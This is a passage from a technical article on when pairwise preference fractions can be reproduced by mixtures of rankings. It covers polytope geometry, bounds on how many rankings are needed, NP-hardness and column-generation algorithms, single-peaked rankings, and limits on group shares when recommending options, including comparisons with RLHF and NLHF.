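Geometry explains why the number of rankings that is enough does not depend on the number of options. With N pairs, every ranking is at a distance of √N/2 from the centre of the polytope, where all the fractions are ½. A root mean square error of e corresponds to a distance of e√N. In the approximate Carathéodory theorem for ordinary distance, as stated in *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond*, the number of corners that is enough depends only on the ratio of these two distances, so N cancels. Barman showed in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs* (2014) that some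 sets of points require a mixture of at least 1/(4ε²) points to get within a distance of ε, but this leaves open whether rankings could need fewer.

Real tables may well be easier than these bounds suggest. In an experiment, Almanza and colleagues fitted mixtures of any size to tables of data from elections and other sources. The average error was about 0.001 at most, and zero for the elections. They then tried several methods of cutting each mixture down to ten rankings, and two approximated every table well. The largest table mentioned in the paper, from a collection of joke ratings called Jester, has 100 options, and matching a table of that size exactly could take thousands of rankings. Drawing ten rankings at random guarantees only that the root mean square error can be kept to about 16 points. The methods can do better because they choose the rankings to suit the table. Almanza and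 colleagues also point out that a linear program can find the best weights for any fixed set of rankings. Their error measure is an average, so a few pairs could still have large errors.

### Getting only the majorities right

When we only care which option wins each pair, it is natural to give every voter equal weight, as voting theorists do. McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each pair, or n(n−1) in total, which is 90 for ten options. A mixture of 46 rankings can reproduce the same fractions exactly, though its weights may be unequal.

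A round-robin schedule, as in a sports league, needs far fewer voters. In each round of such a schedule, every option meets at most one other, and over n rounds every pair meets once. Milans, Schreiber and West (2011), in *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments*, use two rankings per round. With four options, suppose that the round pairs a with b and c with d, and that a and c should win. The two rankings are

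a, b, c, d

c, d, a, b

Both rankings put a above b and c above d, and they disagree about every other pair. The two rankings for each round therefore favour the right winners in that round and cancel out on all other pairs. This gives 2n rankings, in which each desired winner comes out ahead n + 1 times. We can remove any one ranking without losing a majority, so 2n − 1 rankings are enough.

If n is even, n − 1 rounds are enough. Ten options then need 18 rankings and get majorities of 10/18, or 55.6%, compared with McGarvey's 51.1%. With fewer than 64 options, the majorities are also larger than Alon's theorem guarantees with c = 1/16. With more than 64, Alon's are larger because their margin over 50% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

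*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stearns reduced the number of rankings needed for n options to n + 2 in 1959, and that Fiol later lowered it slightly further. In 1964, Erdős and Moser showed that a constant times n/log n rankings are enough. Two rankings can settle every pair between two groups of options at once. If every member of a group U should beat every member of a group V, one ranking can list U and then V, and the other can do the same with the order inside each group reversed. The two rankings then agree on all the pairs between U and V and cancel out inside the groups. The same two rankings can handle several such pairs of groups if the second lists the pairs of groups in the opposite order.

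No method can reproduce every arrangement of majorities with far fewer than n/log n voters, because small crowds have too few combinations of rankings. Each of k voters has one of n! rankings, so there are at most (n!)^k crowds, but there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) arrangements of majorities. With 19 options, three voters can have about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ combinations of rankings, but there are about 3.0 × 10⁵¹ arrangements, so some arrangement must need more than three voters. For large n, this argument shows that k must be at least about 0.35 n/ln n. Stearns used a similar argument to get a lower bound of 0.55 n/log n for arrangements that may include ties.

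Unequal weights don't change the order of magnitude. There are fewer than 2^(k²) ways for k weights to decide which groups of voters form a majority, and this factor is too small to matter when k is around n/log n. The 1/ε² in the bound for the largest error is therefore also close to the best possible. With about 1/(256ε²) options, Alon's theorem gives every arrangement a mixture with majorities of at least ½ + ε. Any mixture that approximates this one with errors below ε has the same majorities, so for some arrangements it needs at least on the order of (1/ε²)/log(1/ε) rankings.

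Alon also shows that a sample of at most 1,024 n ln n rankings from his mixture, weighted equally, can keep every majority at ½ + 1/(32√n) or more, which is half the full mixture's guaranteed margin. Because the constant 1,024 is so large, Carathéodory's theorem gives a smaller mixture when there are fewer than about 20,000 options, and that mixture keeps the whole margin.

For small numbers of options, the counting argument greatly overestimates what a few voters can do. It rules out three voters only when there are at least 19 options, but three voters already fail for some arrangements of eight. Bachmeier and colleagues confirmed by computer that five voters are enough for every arrangement of up to ten options. Counting also proves that some arrangement of 41 options needs more than five voters, but it doesn't identify one. The only specific examples that Bachmeier and colleagues knew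 of in 2017 were Paley tournaments with more than 600 million options. Five voters cannot produce these tournaments because five voters always leave a group of 12 or fewer options such that every other option loses to at least one of them, and these tournaments have no such group.

Actual majorities are usually much simpler. Bachmeier and colleagues examined 354 complete sets of majorities from PrefLib, an online library of preference data on subjects such as films, sushi and Formula 1 races. A single ranking is enough for 294 of them because they contain no cycles. Another 58 need three rankings. One set with 240 options needs five, and the computation for the remaining set, which has 242 options, didn't finish within a day.

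### What two or three rankings cannot do

Two rankings with weights w and 1 − w can produce only four different fractions: 0, w, 1 − w and 1. They therefore cannot reproduce the pattern with 70%, 80% and 80%. Three rankings can produce up to eight different fractions, and k rankings up to 2^k, one for each way of choosing which of them put a above b. If the weights are equal, k rankings can produce only k + 1 fractions. With three equally weighted rankings, the closest fraction to a 55% majority is two thirds, which is off by about 11.7 percentage points.

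Two rankings also can't produce a majority cycle. If their weights differ, the majority matches the heavier ranking on every pair. If the weights are equal, there is a majority only on pairs where both rankings agree.

Three equal voters can produce majority cycles, but Milans and colleagues show that any n options include at least √n with no majority cycle among them. Erdős and Szekeres proved that any two rankings of n options order some √n of them in either exactly the same way or exactly opposite ways. If two voters order these options the same way, they form a majority and their order wins. If they order them in opposite ways, their votes cancel out and the third voter decides every pair. With 10,000 options, three voters therefore always leave a group of at least 100 without a cycle. If coin tosses decided each pair instead, the largest such group would almost always have at most 27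 options.

The bound is nearly exact, since Milans and colleagues also construct three rankings of 10,000 options whose majorities have no cycle-free group of more than 199 options. For any fixed number of voters, the guaranteed size of a cycle-free group still grows as a power of the number of options, but the exponent shrinks as the number of voters rises. A few rankings can therefore reproduce a set of majorities with no large cycle-free group only when there are few options.

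### Patterns that no mixture can reproduce

The bounds on fractions all assume that the pattern is realizable. If the pattern lies outside the polytope, adding rankings improves the fit only until the mixture reaches the nearest realizable pattern.

A loop of three 70% majorities, for example, exceeds the triangle inequality's limit by 0.1, so the three errors add up to at least 0.1 and at least one of them must be 3.3 percentage points or more. Condorcet's three voters, with majorities of 2/3, already reach this minimum, so adding voters cannot reduce the largest error.

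We can adapt the sampling argument to such cases. Suppose that the best mixture has a fraction q for a pair where the crowd has p. If we draw k rankings from that mixture, the expected squared error for the pair is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/k.

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first does not, and it can be large. Suppose a coin toss decides the winner of each pair among many options, and the crowd unanimously prefers each winner. The mean squared error of even the best mixture is then typically close to ¼. An equal mixture of one ranking and its reverse does about as well, because it makes every fraction ½.

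McGarvey's theorem covers majority directions whether or not the fractions are realizable, so the last row of the table below applies to any pattern without ties. The first four rows apply only to realizable patterns. The table lists how many rankings are enough, not how hard they are to find.

| What the mixture must match | Rankings that are enough | For 10 options | For 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
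| Every fraction exactly | n(n−1)/2 + 1 | 46 | 4,951 |
| Every fraction within 0.05 | about 200 ln(n(n−1)), or the exact bound if smaller | 46 | about 1,840 |
| Fractions with a mean squared error of 0.0025 | 100, or the exact bound if smaller | 46 | 100 |
| Fractions with a mean squared error of 0.01 | 25, or the exact bound if smaller | 25 | 25 |
| Majority directions only | a constant times n/log n | 5 | 102 (some arrangements need at least 11) |

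## How hard is it to test a pattern or find the best mixture?

Computers can now exactly test patterns with up to about 35 options. No known method stays fast as the number of options grows, and none can unless P = NP. It is easier to find a mixture whose average error is close to the smallest possible. Some special kinds of ranking also have a quick exact test.

### A linear program with one variable per ranking

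A *linear program* is the problem of choosing numbers that make a weighted sum as small or as large as possible, subject to linear inequalities. Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma (2014), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, write the test for realizability in this form. Every ranking R gets a weight w(R) that is zero or more, but the weights no longer have to sum to one. The program is then to

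minimize the sum of w(R) over all rankings,

subject to: (the sum of w(R) over the rankings with a above b) ≥ p(a,b), for every ordered pair.

The total is never below 1, because each ranking puts either a above b or b above a, and these two groups need weights of at least p(a,b) and p(b,a), which sum to 1. If the smallest total is exactly 1, each group has exactly the weight it needs, so the weights form a mixture that matches every fraction. If the smallest total is larger than 1, the pattern is not realizable. For example, a loop of three 70% majorities needs a total of 1.05, with 0.35 on each of abc, bca and cab.

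Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual has a variable y(a,b) ≥ 0 for each ordered pair:

maximize the sum of p(a,b) × y(a,b) over all ordered pairs,

subject to: (the sum of y(a,b) over the pairs that R places with a above b) ≤ 1, for every ranking R.

This is the bet against the crowd described earlier. The trader sells y(a,b) tickets for a over b and tries to collect as much as possible without ever paying out more than $1. With the loop of 70% majorities, selling half a ticket for each step brings in $1.05.

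Both programs are too large to write out in full when there are many options. With 20 options, the first has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ variables, and the dual has 380 variables but 2.4 × 10¹⁸ constraints. We can check all the dual's constraints at once by finding the ranking with the largest payout, because if that ranking satisfies its constraint, all the others do too.

Finding this ranking is the linear ordering problem. Computer scientists often state it as a minimization problem called *minimum feedback arc set*. Each pair (a, b) with tickets becomes an arrow from a to b, weighted by its number of tickets. An arrow points backwards if the ranking places a below b. The total weight of the arrows is the same for every ranking, so the ranking with the largest payout is the one with the least weight on backward arrows.

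### Why a fast general test is unlikely

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. We could use the linear programs above to test patterns quickly if we could find the best ranking quickly. To prove that testing is hard, we need the converse, which Halpern and colleagues provide. Suppose that a polynomial-time test for realizability exists, and take any set of arrows between n options.

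1. For a single ranking, the number of backward arrows is a sum of zeros and ones, with one term per arrow. Replacing these with preference fractions extends the count to any realizable pattern, for which it is the average number of backward arrows in the mixture. The count is linear, so its minimum over the linear ordering polytope is at a corner, which is a ranking. Minimizing over the polytope therefore solves the feedback arc set problem.
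2. A theorem by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver turns a membership test for a convex body into a method for minimizing linear functions over it. Roughly speaking, we can start at a point inside, move outwards until the test fails, and learn from nearby points how the boundary is tilted. The method needs only polynomially many tests, provided that the body contains a ball that isn't too small and fits inside one that isn't too large.
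3. The linear ordering polytope meets this condition. Take the pattern in which every fraction is ½ as the centre, and let N be the number of pairs. McGarvey's couples show that every pattern within a distance of 1/(2√N) is realizable, and no ranking is further away than √N/2. The larger radius is only N times the smaller one, and the running time depends on the logarithm of this ratio.
4. The method gives the minimum only approximately. But the minimum number of backward arrows is a whole number, so an error of less than ½ disappears when we round.

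A fast test would therefore give a fast algorithm for minimum feedback arc set.

Finding a mixture is just as hard, even for patterns we know are realizable. An algorithm that always found a mixture for these patterns within a known time limit could also test whether any pattern is realizable. We would run it on the pattern, stop it at the time limit, and check whether its output reproduces the fractions. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem remains hard even when there is only one prompt and the developers know every preference fraction exactly.

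It is usually easier to verify that a mixture can reproduce a pattern than to verify that none can. Anyone can check a mixture of at most N + 1 rankings by adding up the weights, but checking that a bundle of tickets guarantees a profit is NP-hard in general. It is easy for well-known bundles such as the triangle inequalities and the fences.

The hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, which is still unproven. It also concerns how the time grows with the number of options, n, so it doesn't apply to any fixed n. For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are enough to test a pattern, and for six or seven a computer can check the complete list of facets. NP-hardness also doesn't imply that the time must grow exponentially, or that typical patterns are as hard as the worst ones.

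### Average error and largest error

If no mixture reproduces a pattern exactly, we may still want the closest one. Almanza and colleagues measure the distance in two ways, by the average error over all pairs and by the largest error on any single pair. Each gives a linear program similar to the one above, except that the weights now have to sum to one and extra variables record how far each fraction is from its target.

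The duals are again bets, but with limits on how much the trader can sell:

- The smallest possible sum of the errors equals the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by selling at most one ticket per pair.
- The smallest possible value of the largest error equals the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by selling at most one ticket in total, which can be split into fractions and spread over the pairs.

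For the loop of 70% majorities, the first trader sells one ticket per step, and the second sells a third of a ticket per step. Their guaranteed profits of 10 cents and 3.3 cents match the smallest errors given earlier.

Minimizing either error exactly is NP-hard, because the minimum is zero only when the pattern is realizable. The two errors differ in difficulty when we accept a result slightly above the minimum. Almanza and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance, their algorithm RIPPLE can find in polynomial time a mixture whose average error is within that tolerance of the minimum.

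RIPPLE relies on a 1999 algorithm by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan, which quickly finds a ranking whose payout falls short of the best by at most a small fraction of n² tickets. This is accurate enough for the average error, because the trader can sell only one ticket per pair and the shortfall is averaged over roughly n²/2 pairs.

For the largest error, the trader may put everything on a few pairs, and a shortfall of that size could then exceed the whole payout. Almanza and colleagues build bundles in which the number of pairs is only proportional to the number of options, and prove that for these bundles it is NP-hard to find a ranking within a certain fixed distance of the best payout. RIPPLE's approach therefore doesn't carry over to the largest error.

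The guarantee for the average error is mostly of theoretical interest. The running time of the Frieze–Kannan algorithm includes a term that is 2 raised to a power of about 1/δ², where δ is the tolerance, so for a tolerance of 0.01 the exponent is around 10,000. RIPPLE also uses the ellipsoid method, a way of solving linear programs that is usually slow in practice.

A small average error also doesn't show a pattern is realizable. Suppose a table of 100 options contains one loop of 70% majorities and a mixture can match everything outside the loop. The errors then sum to only 0.1 over 4,950 pairs, an average of 0.00002, but no mixture reproduces the table.

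### Adding one ranking at a time

The practical methods start with a few rankings and add others as needed, a technique called *column generation*. Almanza and colleagues' version, RUMRUNNER, repeats two steps. The first step finds the weights on the current rankings that give the smallest average error. The dual of this small optimization problem assigns a value to each pairwise preference. The second step looks for a ranking whose preferences have a larger total value than those of any current ranking, and adds it to the list. When no such ranking exists, the mixture is the best possible.

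Take the cyclic pattern from earlier, with p(a,b) = 0.70, p(b,c) = 0.65 and p(c,a) = 0.60, and start with the ranking abc:

| Round | Ranking added | Best weights, in order of addition | a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | cba | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | cab | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
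| 4 | bca | 0.40, 0.05, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 |

After the first round, the mixture has too little support for b over a, c over b and c over a. The ranking cba has all three preferences, so it is added next. The second mixture has too little support for a over b and c over a. Each of its two components has one of these preferences, while cab has both, so cab is added. The third mixture (one of several that tie for the smallest error) has too little support for b over c and c over a. Only bca has both preferences, and adding it makes the fourth mixture exact.

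For the loop of three 70% majorities, the procedure ends with equal weights on abc, bca and cab. All three steps of the loop fall short of 70%, but no ranking contains more than two of them, so adding another ranking would not reduce the error. The final values are 1 for each step of the loop. These are the coefficients of the triangle inequality, and they prove that the remaining error is unavoidable.

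With many options, the second step is the hard one. RUMRUNNER uses a local search, which starts from a random ranking and makes small changes for as long as they improve the total. It repeats this from up to 100 starting points. The search can still miss a useful ranking, and the procedure then stops too early. The resulting mixture is valid, but a better one may exist.

Smeulders and colleagues use the same technique for the yes-or-no test, with an exact solver for the second step. They tried it on patterns with 20 options:

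| How they made the pattern | Number of patterns | Average time (seconds) | Rankings generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fractions | 10 | 6.2 | 77 |
| Mixture of 5 random rankings | 5 | 1,249 | 1,409 |
| Mixture of 10 | 5 | 63 | 400 |
| Mixture of 20 | 5 | 32 | 248 |

None of the random patterns was realizable. A random table of this size almost certainly violates a triangle inequality, so the speed of these rejections isn't very informative. Among the realizable patterns, those made from the fewest rankings took the longest. Smeulders and colleagues explain that these patterns lie closer to the boundary of the polytope, where only a few sets of rankings can produce them. Patterns made from more rankings tend to lie nearer the centre, where many different mixtures can produce them.

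### Rankings as paths through a network

We can find the best ranking exactly without going through all n! of them. Build the ranking from the top down. Once we have chosen which options go in the first k places, their internal order doesn't affect the best way to arrange the rest, so we only need to remember the best order for each set. Let V(S) be the largest payout from the pairs inside a set S. If b is the lowest option in S, every other option in S is above it, so

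V(S) = the largest value, over all b in S, of [V(S without b) + the sum of y(a,b) over the other options a in S].

Working up from the empty set to the full set gives the best ranking. This method dates from a 1964 paper by Eugene Lawler. For n options, it handles 2ⁿ sets instead of n! rankings, which is about a million sets for 20 options.

The same idea gives a compact description of the polytope. Draw a network with a node for each set of options and an arrow from each set to every set that has one more option. Each ranking is then a path from the empty set to the full set, and a mixture sends one unit of *flow* through the network, divided among the paths according to their weights. For the ten people at the start of this article (five with A, B, C; three with B, A, C; two with C, A, B), the flow is:

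| Arrow | Flow |
|---|---|
| empty set → {A} | 0.5 |
| empty set → {B} | 0.3 |
| empty set → {C} | 0.2 |
| {A} → {A, B} | 0.5 |
| {B} → {A, B} | 0.3 |
| {C} → {A, C} | 0.2 |
| {A, B} → {A, B, C} | 0.8 |
| {A, C} → {A, B, C} | 0.2 |

The fraction p(a,b) is the total flow on the arrows that add b to a set already containing a. For A over B, these are the arrows from {A} to {A, B} and from {A, C} to the full set, which carry 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

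A pattern is realizable exactly when some flow of one unit produces its fractions in this way. No arrow can carry a negative amount, and at every set except the first and last, as much must flow in as out. To turn such a flow into a mixture, we pick any path from the first set to the last along which all the flows are positive, and make it a component with the smallest flow on the path as its weight. We then subtract that weight from each arrow on the path and repeat until no flow is left.

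A description that uses extra variables like this is called an *extended formulation*. Davis-Stober and colleagues, who developed this one for preference models, count one inequality per arrow, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total. With five options, that makes 80 inequalities, twice the number of facets, but with eight it makes 1,024, compared with hundreds of millions of facets.

Davis-Stober and colleagues report that any extended formulation of the linear ordering polytope for n options has at least (3/2)^⌊n/2⌋ inequalities, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down, so the number still grows exponentially. For 100 options, it is more than 600 million. Unlike the hardness result, this bound doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. But it applies only to descriptions by linear inequalities and doesn't rule out fast algorithms of other kinds.

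The fastest recent methods combine the network with column generation. Chang and colleagues look for the realizable pattern with the smallest sum of squared errors, and find each new ranking as a shortest path through the network. The calculation consists of a huge number of simple steps that a graphics processor can carry out in parallel. On pairwise data, it is often at least 100 times faster than the best earlier method, which could take more than a week for 35 options. Memory now limits the number of options. A desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory can handle up to 35, for which the network has about 34 billion sets, and each further option doubles that number.

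Speed matters because statistical tests often repeat the calculation many times on resampled data. For one set of experimental choices among 25 options, Chang and colleagues cut the time for such a test from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. Testing choices made by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, took them about two minutes, while the existing methods had not finished after 24 hours. No mixture of rankings could account for either model's choices.

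Retailers face a related problem when they estimate customers' rankings from sales. Sales data record choices from sets larger than pairs, so finding each new ranking is a generalization of the linear ordering problem. Costa, Berbeglia and colleagues (2026), in *Modern column generation for estimating single- and multi-purchase ranked list choice models*, also use dynamic programming, the type of method Lawler used, for this step. Their program was nearly 40 times faster than an earlier one on problems with 10 products and 6,000 transactions.

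### How well mixtures fit real tables

Almanza and colleagues used RUMRUNNER for the fits to real tables described in the previous section. The fits were exact for the election tables, and the average error for the others was on the order of 1/n².

An exact fit needs no further proof, but a small positive error could mean either that the table isn't realizable or that the search missed a ranking. To find out, Almanza and colleagues applied Lawler's method to the values from the last round. Only 28 of the 35 options in a table called SF had pairs with nonzero values. The calculation took less than a minute and confirmed that no mixture has a smaller average error, so the SF table is not realizable. For the joke ratings in Jester, with 100 options, the same calculation would have involved about 10³⁰ sets. They therefore have no lower bound above zero on the error for Jester, and its table may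 be realizable.

A partial answer is often possible when the final values don't amount to a proof. For any bundle with at most one ticket per pair, the amount collected minus the largest payout is a lower bound on the sum of the errors. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates*, compute such bounds by running an exact search once, at the end. They extend RUMRUNNER to choices from sets of up to five options and test it on eight datasets of 6 to 16 options. For pairs, every fit was exact and used n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, the number that almost all realizable patterns require.

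These fits are weaker evidence for mixtures than they may seem, because the data come from people who were asked for rankings. One dataset consists of complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi, so some mixture was certain to fit it perfectly. In the five election datasets, each ballot ranks some of the candidates, and Chierichetti and colleagues convert it into pairwise choices that are consistent with one another. A perfect fit isn't guaranteed for these datasets, because different voters contribute to different pairs.

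Larger sets are harder to fit than pairs. For an election with 11 candidates, a mixture fit the pairwise fractions exactly. But when Chierichetti and colleagues counted how often each candidate came first in sets of five, the mixture they found had an average error of 0.0535, where the error for a set is the sum of the differences for its five candidates. They proved that no mixture could get below 0.0521. Only voters who ranked all five candidates count towards a set, so different sets reflect different groups of voters, which may be why no single mixture fits them all.

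### Single-peaked rankings

The test becomes easy if we allow only certain rankings, such as *single-peaked* ones. Suppose the options lie along a line, like room temperatures from cold to warm. A ranking is single-peaked if it has a favourite and places options lower as they get further from it in either direction. People can still disagree about whether a slightly cold room is better than a slightly warm one, so n options allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings.

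Smeulders and colleagues prove that a mixture of single-peaked rankings can reproduce a pattern exactly when we can place the options on a line so that

p(i,j) ≤ p(i,k) whenever j lies between i and k.

The condition is necessary because anyone who prefers i to j has their favourite on i's side of j, so they also prefer j to k, and therefore i to k.

To see that it is sufficient, give each member of the crowd a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each pair, a person prefers the option on the left if u is less than the share of the crowd that should prefer it, and otherwise the one on the right. This gives every pair the right fraction, and the condition ensures that nobody's preferences form a loop. Suppose that i, j and k stand in this order from left to right. A person who prefers i to j and j to k has u < p(i,j) ≤ p(i,k), so they also prefer i to k. The same argument from right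 to left excludes the opposite loop. (Smeulders and colleagues use a longer procedure that removes one ranking at a time.)

For example, suppose that 30% of an office prefers 18 degrees to 20, 40% prefers 18 to 22, and 60% prefers 20 to 22. The condition holds, and the construction gives four groups:

| Values of u | Share | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 30% | 18, 20, 22 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 20, 18, 22 |
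| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 20, 22, 18 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | 22, 20, 18 |

We don't need to know the order of the options in advance. If option e is at the left end of the line, the condition requires that p(e,j) not fall as j moves to the right. Sorting the other options by this fraction gives their order, except for ties, which take some extra comparisons. We can try each option as the left end and check the condition for every triple. With 100 options, a computer can check all of the roughly 16 million triples in seconds.

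With three options, single-peaked mixtures can produce half of all patterns, while mixtures of any rankings can produce two thirds. Single-peaked mixtures never produce a majority cycle. The choices of Jim's advisor form such a cycle, so they fail the test for single-peaked mixtures, even though a mixture of three unrestricted rankings reproduces them exactly.

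## What does a fitting mixture reveal about the crowd?

A mixture that fits a pattern describes one crowd that could have produced it. Usually many other crowds could have produced it too, and they can differ in basic ways, such as how many people like a given option best. The pairwise fractions limit how much these crowds can differ, sometimes to a narrow range.

### Different crowds with the same fractions

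Suppose a crowd splits evenly on every pair of three options, a, b and c. If its members hold all six rankings in equal numbers, a third of them rank b first. If half hold abc and half hold cba, nobody ranks b first. If half hold bac and half hold cab, half the crowd ranks b first.

These crowds have the same fractions because a ranking and its reverse, given equal weight, split evenly on every pair. We can therefore take equal weight from abc and cba and split it equally between bac and cab without changing any fraction. With three options, every change that preserves the fractions is a combination of such exchanges. With more options, many other kinds of change also preserve them. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, but the weights must satisfy only 46 equations, one for each pair and one requiring the weights to sum to 1.

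The fractions do determine each option's average position. Adding up p(x,b) over all the other options x gives the average number of options that people rank above b. In all three crowds this number is 1, so b is second on average. But we can't tell from the fractions whether everybody finds b middling or half the crowd loves it and half hates it.

With three options, the mixture is unique only if the pattern is on the surface of the polytope. All the facets are triangles, and a point in a triangle is an average of the corners in only one way. For example, only equal weights on her three rankings produce the choices of Jim's advisor. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove more generally that when a survey asks each person one question, the mixture is unique if the pattern lies on a face that is a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional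 equivalent of a triangle. With four or more options, many faces are not simplexes.

### Crowds without consistent rankings

A realizable pattern doesn't show that anyone in the crowd has a consistent ranking. If half the people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other half have the opposite preference in each pair, every fraction is again ½.

The pattern with 70%, 80% and 80% from the start of this article could also come from a partly inconsistent crowd. Suppose five people out of ten hold the ranking abc, one holds bac, two prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and two have the reverse circular preferences. Then seven prefer a to b, eight prefer b to c, and eight prefer a to c. Four of the ten have circular preferences, but the fractions are the same as in a crowd where everyone is consistent. Psychologists disagree about whether individuals' preferences are transitive, and they can't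 settle the question with a good fit alone.

A pattern that no mixture of rankings can reproduce is more informative. Suppose 70% of the crowd prefers A to B, 70% prefers B to C, and 70% prefers C to A. These fractions sum to 2.1, so the average person agrees with 2.1 of the three majorities. Someone who ranks the options can agree with at most two, while someone with circular preferences can agree with all three. If everyone has fixed preferences and answers without mistakes, at least 10% of the crowd must therefore have circular preferences.

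The people may not have fixed preferences. Like the researcher who was hiring for one of two posts, they may change their minds from one occasion to the next. Or they may have no preference and choose at random because the survey requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split between two options can come from either kind of crowd, or from one in which half the people always pick the first option and half always pick the second.

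### Limits on first choices

From here on, assume again that everybody has a consistent ranking. People who rank option i first prefer it to every other option, so their share of the crowd is at most the smallest of the fractions p(i,j). Everybody ranks some option first, so the share for i is also at least 1 minus the sum of the upper limits for all the other options.

For the pattern with 70%, 80% and 80%, the limits are:

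| Option | Smallest fraction | Share that may rank it first |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 50% to 70% |
| b | 0.3 | 10% to 30% |
| c | 0.2 | 0% to 20% |

With three options, any shares that respect the upper limits and sum to 1 are possible. Everybody who ranks b first prefers b to c, and nobody who ranks c first does, so the rest of p(b,c) must come from people who rank a first. The upper limits guarantee that this remainder is not negative and that enough people rank a first to supply it. These people can order b and c either way because only those two options remain. The same argument works for the other two pairs.

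An assumption about the crowd can narrow the range. In the office from the previous section, 30% prefer 18 degrees to 20, 40% prefer 18 to 22, and 60% prefer 20 to 22. From these fractions alone, anywhere from 30% to 60% of the office could rank 20 degrees first. But if each person has an ideal temperature and prefers whichever option is closer to it, the 30% who prefer 18 to 20 have an ideal below 19, and the 60% who prefer 20 to 22 have an ideal below 21. So exactly 30% have an ideal between 19 and 21 and rank 20 degrees first. Tatli and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the fractions always determine the mixture if the options lie on a line, but generally not if they lie on a plane or in a higher-dimensional space.

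With more than three options, the smallest fraction can be a poor guide to how many people rank an option first. Suppose half of a crowd ranks five options b, a, e, c, d and the other half ranks them c, a, d, b, e. At least half of the people prefer a to each other option, so the upper limit for a is 50%. But no one in any crowd with this pattern ranks a first. Everybody prefers a to d, so anyone who prefers d to b also prefers a to b. Half of the crowd holds each of these two preferences, so the same people must hold both. Similarly, the people who prefer a to c are exactly those who prefer e to c. Anyone who ranked a first would therefore put d above b and e above c. Since everybody puts b above e and c above d, this person's preferences would form the loop d, b, e, c, d, which no ranking can contain.

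A linear program gives the tightest limits for any number of options:

maximize or minimize the sum of w(R) over all rankings R with i at the top,

subject to: the weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and reproduce every preference fraction.

Every value between the minimum and the maximum is also possible, because any weighted average of two fitting mixtures also fits. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) uses programs of this type to bound the share of any set of rankings, such as those that put a above b and b above c. The programs can leave out the equations for comparisons that nobody made.

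The program has n! variables, but the network from the previous section reduces this number to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. The share that ranks i first is the flow on the arrow from the empty set to {i}.

### Giving each group its share

First-choice shares matter if a system is supposed to serve different groups in proportion to their size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by the option they rank first. They call a list of group shares a *feasible population distribution* if some mixture has those shares and reproduces the observed pattern. Their main theorem about these lists is the upper limit above, that no group's share can exceed its option's smallest fraction.

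The ideal would be to recommend each option with a probability equal to its group's share, as if we picked a member of the crowd at random and followed that person's first choice. Kim and colleagues show that no method can do this from pairwise fractions alone. If abc, bac and cab each have a weight of 1/3, then p(a,b), p(a,c) and p(b,c) are all 2/3. A crowd with two thirds abc and one third cba has the same fractions. The method must treat both crowds in the same way, but the group shares for a, b and c are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in one and 2/3, 0 and 1/3 in the other. (Pairwise calibration has the same limitation, since it concerns only the pairwise fractions.)

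The shortfall can be large. Suppose a crowd splits evenly on every pair of M options. Any method must give some option a probability of at most 1/M. But half the crowd may rank that option first and the other half last, in which case its share should be 1/2 and it receives at most 2/M of that. With ten options, no method can therefore guarantee every group more than 20% of its share.

Kim and colleagues propose making each option's probability proportional to its upper limit. For the pattern with 70%, 80% and 80%, the limits are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2, so the probabilities are 58.3%, 25% and 16.7%. Every group gets at least 1/1.2, or 83.3%, of its share, whichever crowd produced the pattern.

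They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people and compared it with two standard ones. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) favours the options that score highest on a single reward function, and *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) looks for probabilities that no alternative beats in pairwise votes. Kim and colleagues measured how often people preferred each method's recommendation to a randomly chosen film, and what part of its share the worst-served group received:

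| Method | Win rate against a random film | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0% of its share |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0% |
| Proportional to the upper limits | 59.9% | 48.7% |

The upper limits averaged 0.189, which Kim and colleagues consider reasonably tight. But the true shares of 20 groups average 0.05, so the average limit was nearly four times the average share. The limits guarantee each group only about 26% of its share, though the method did better in practice.

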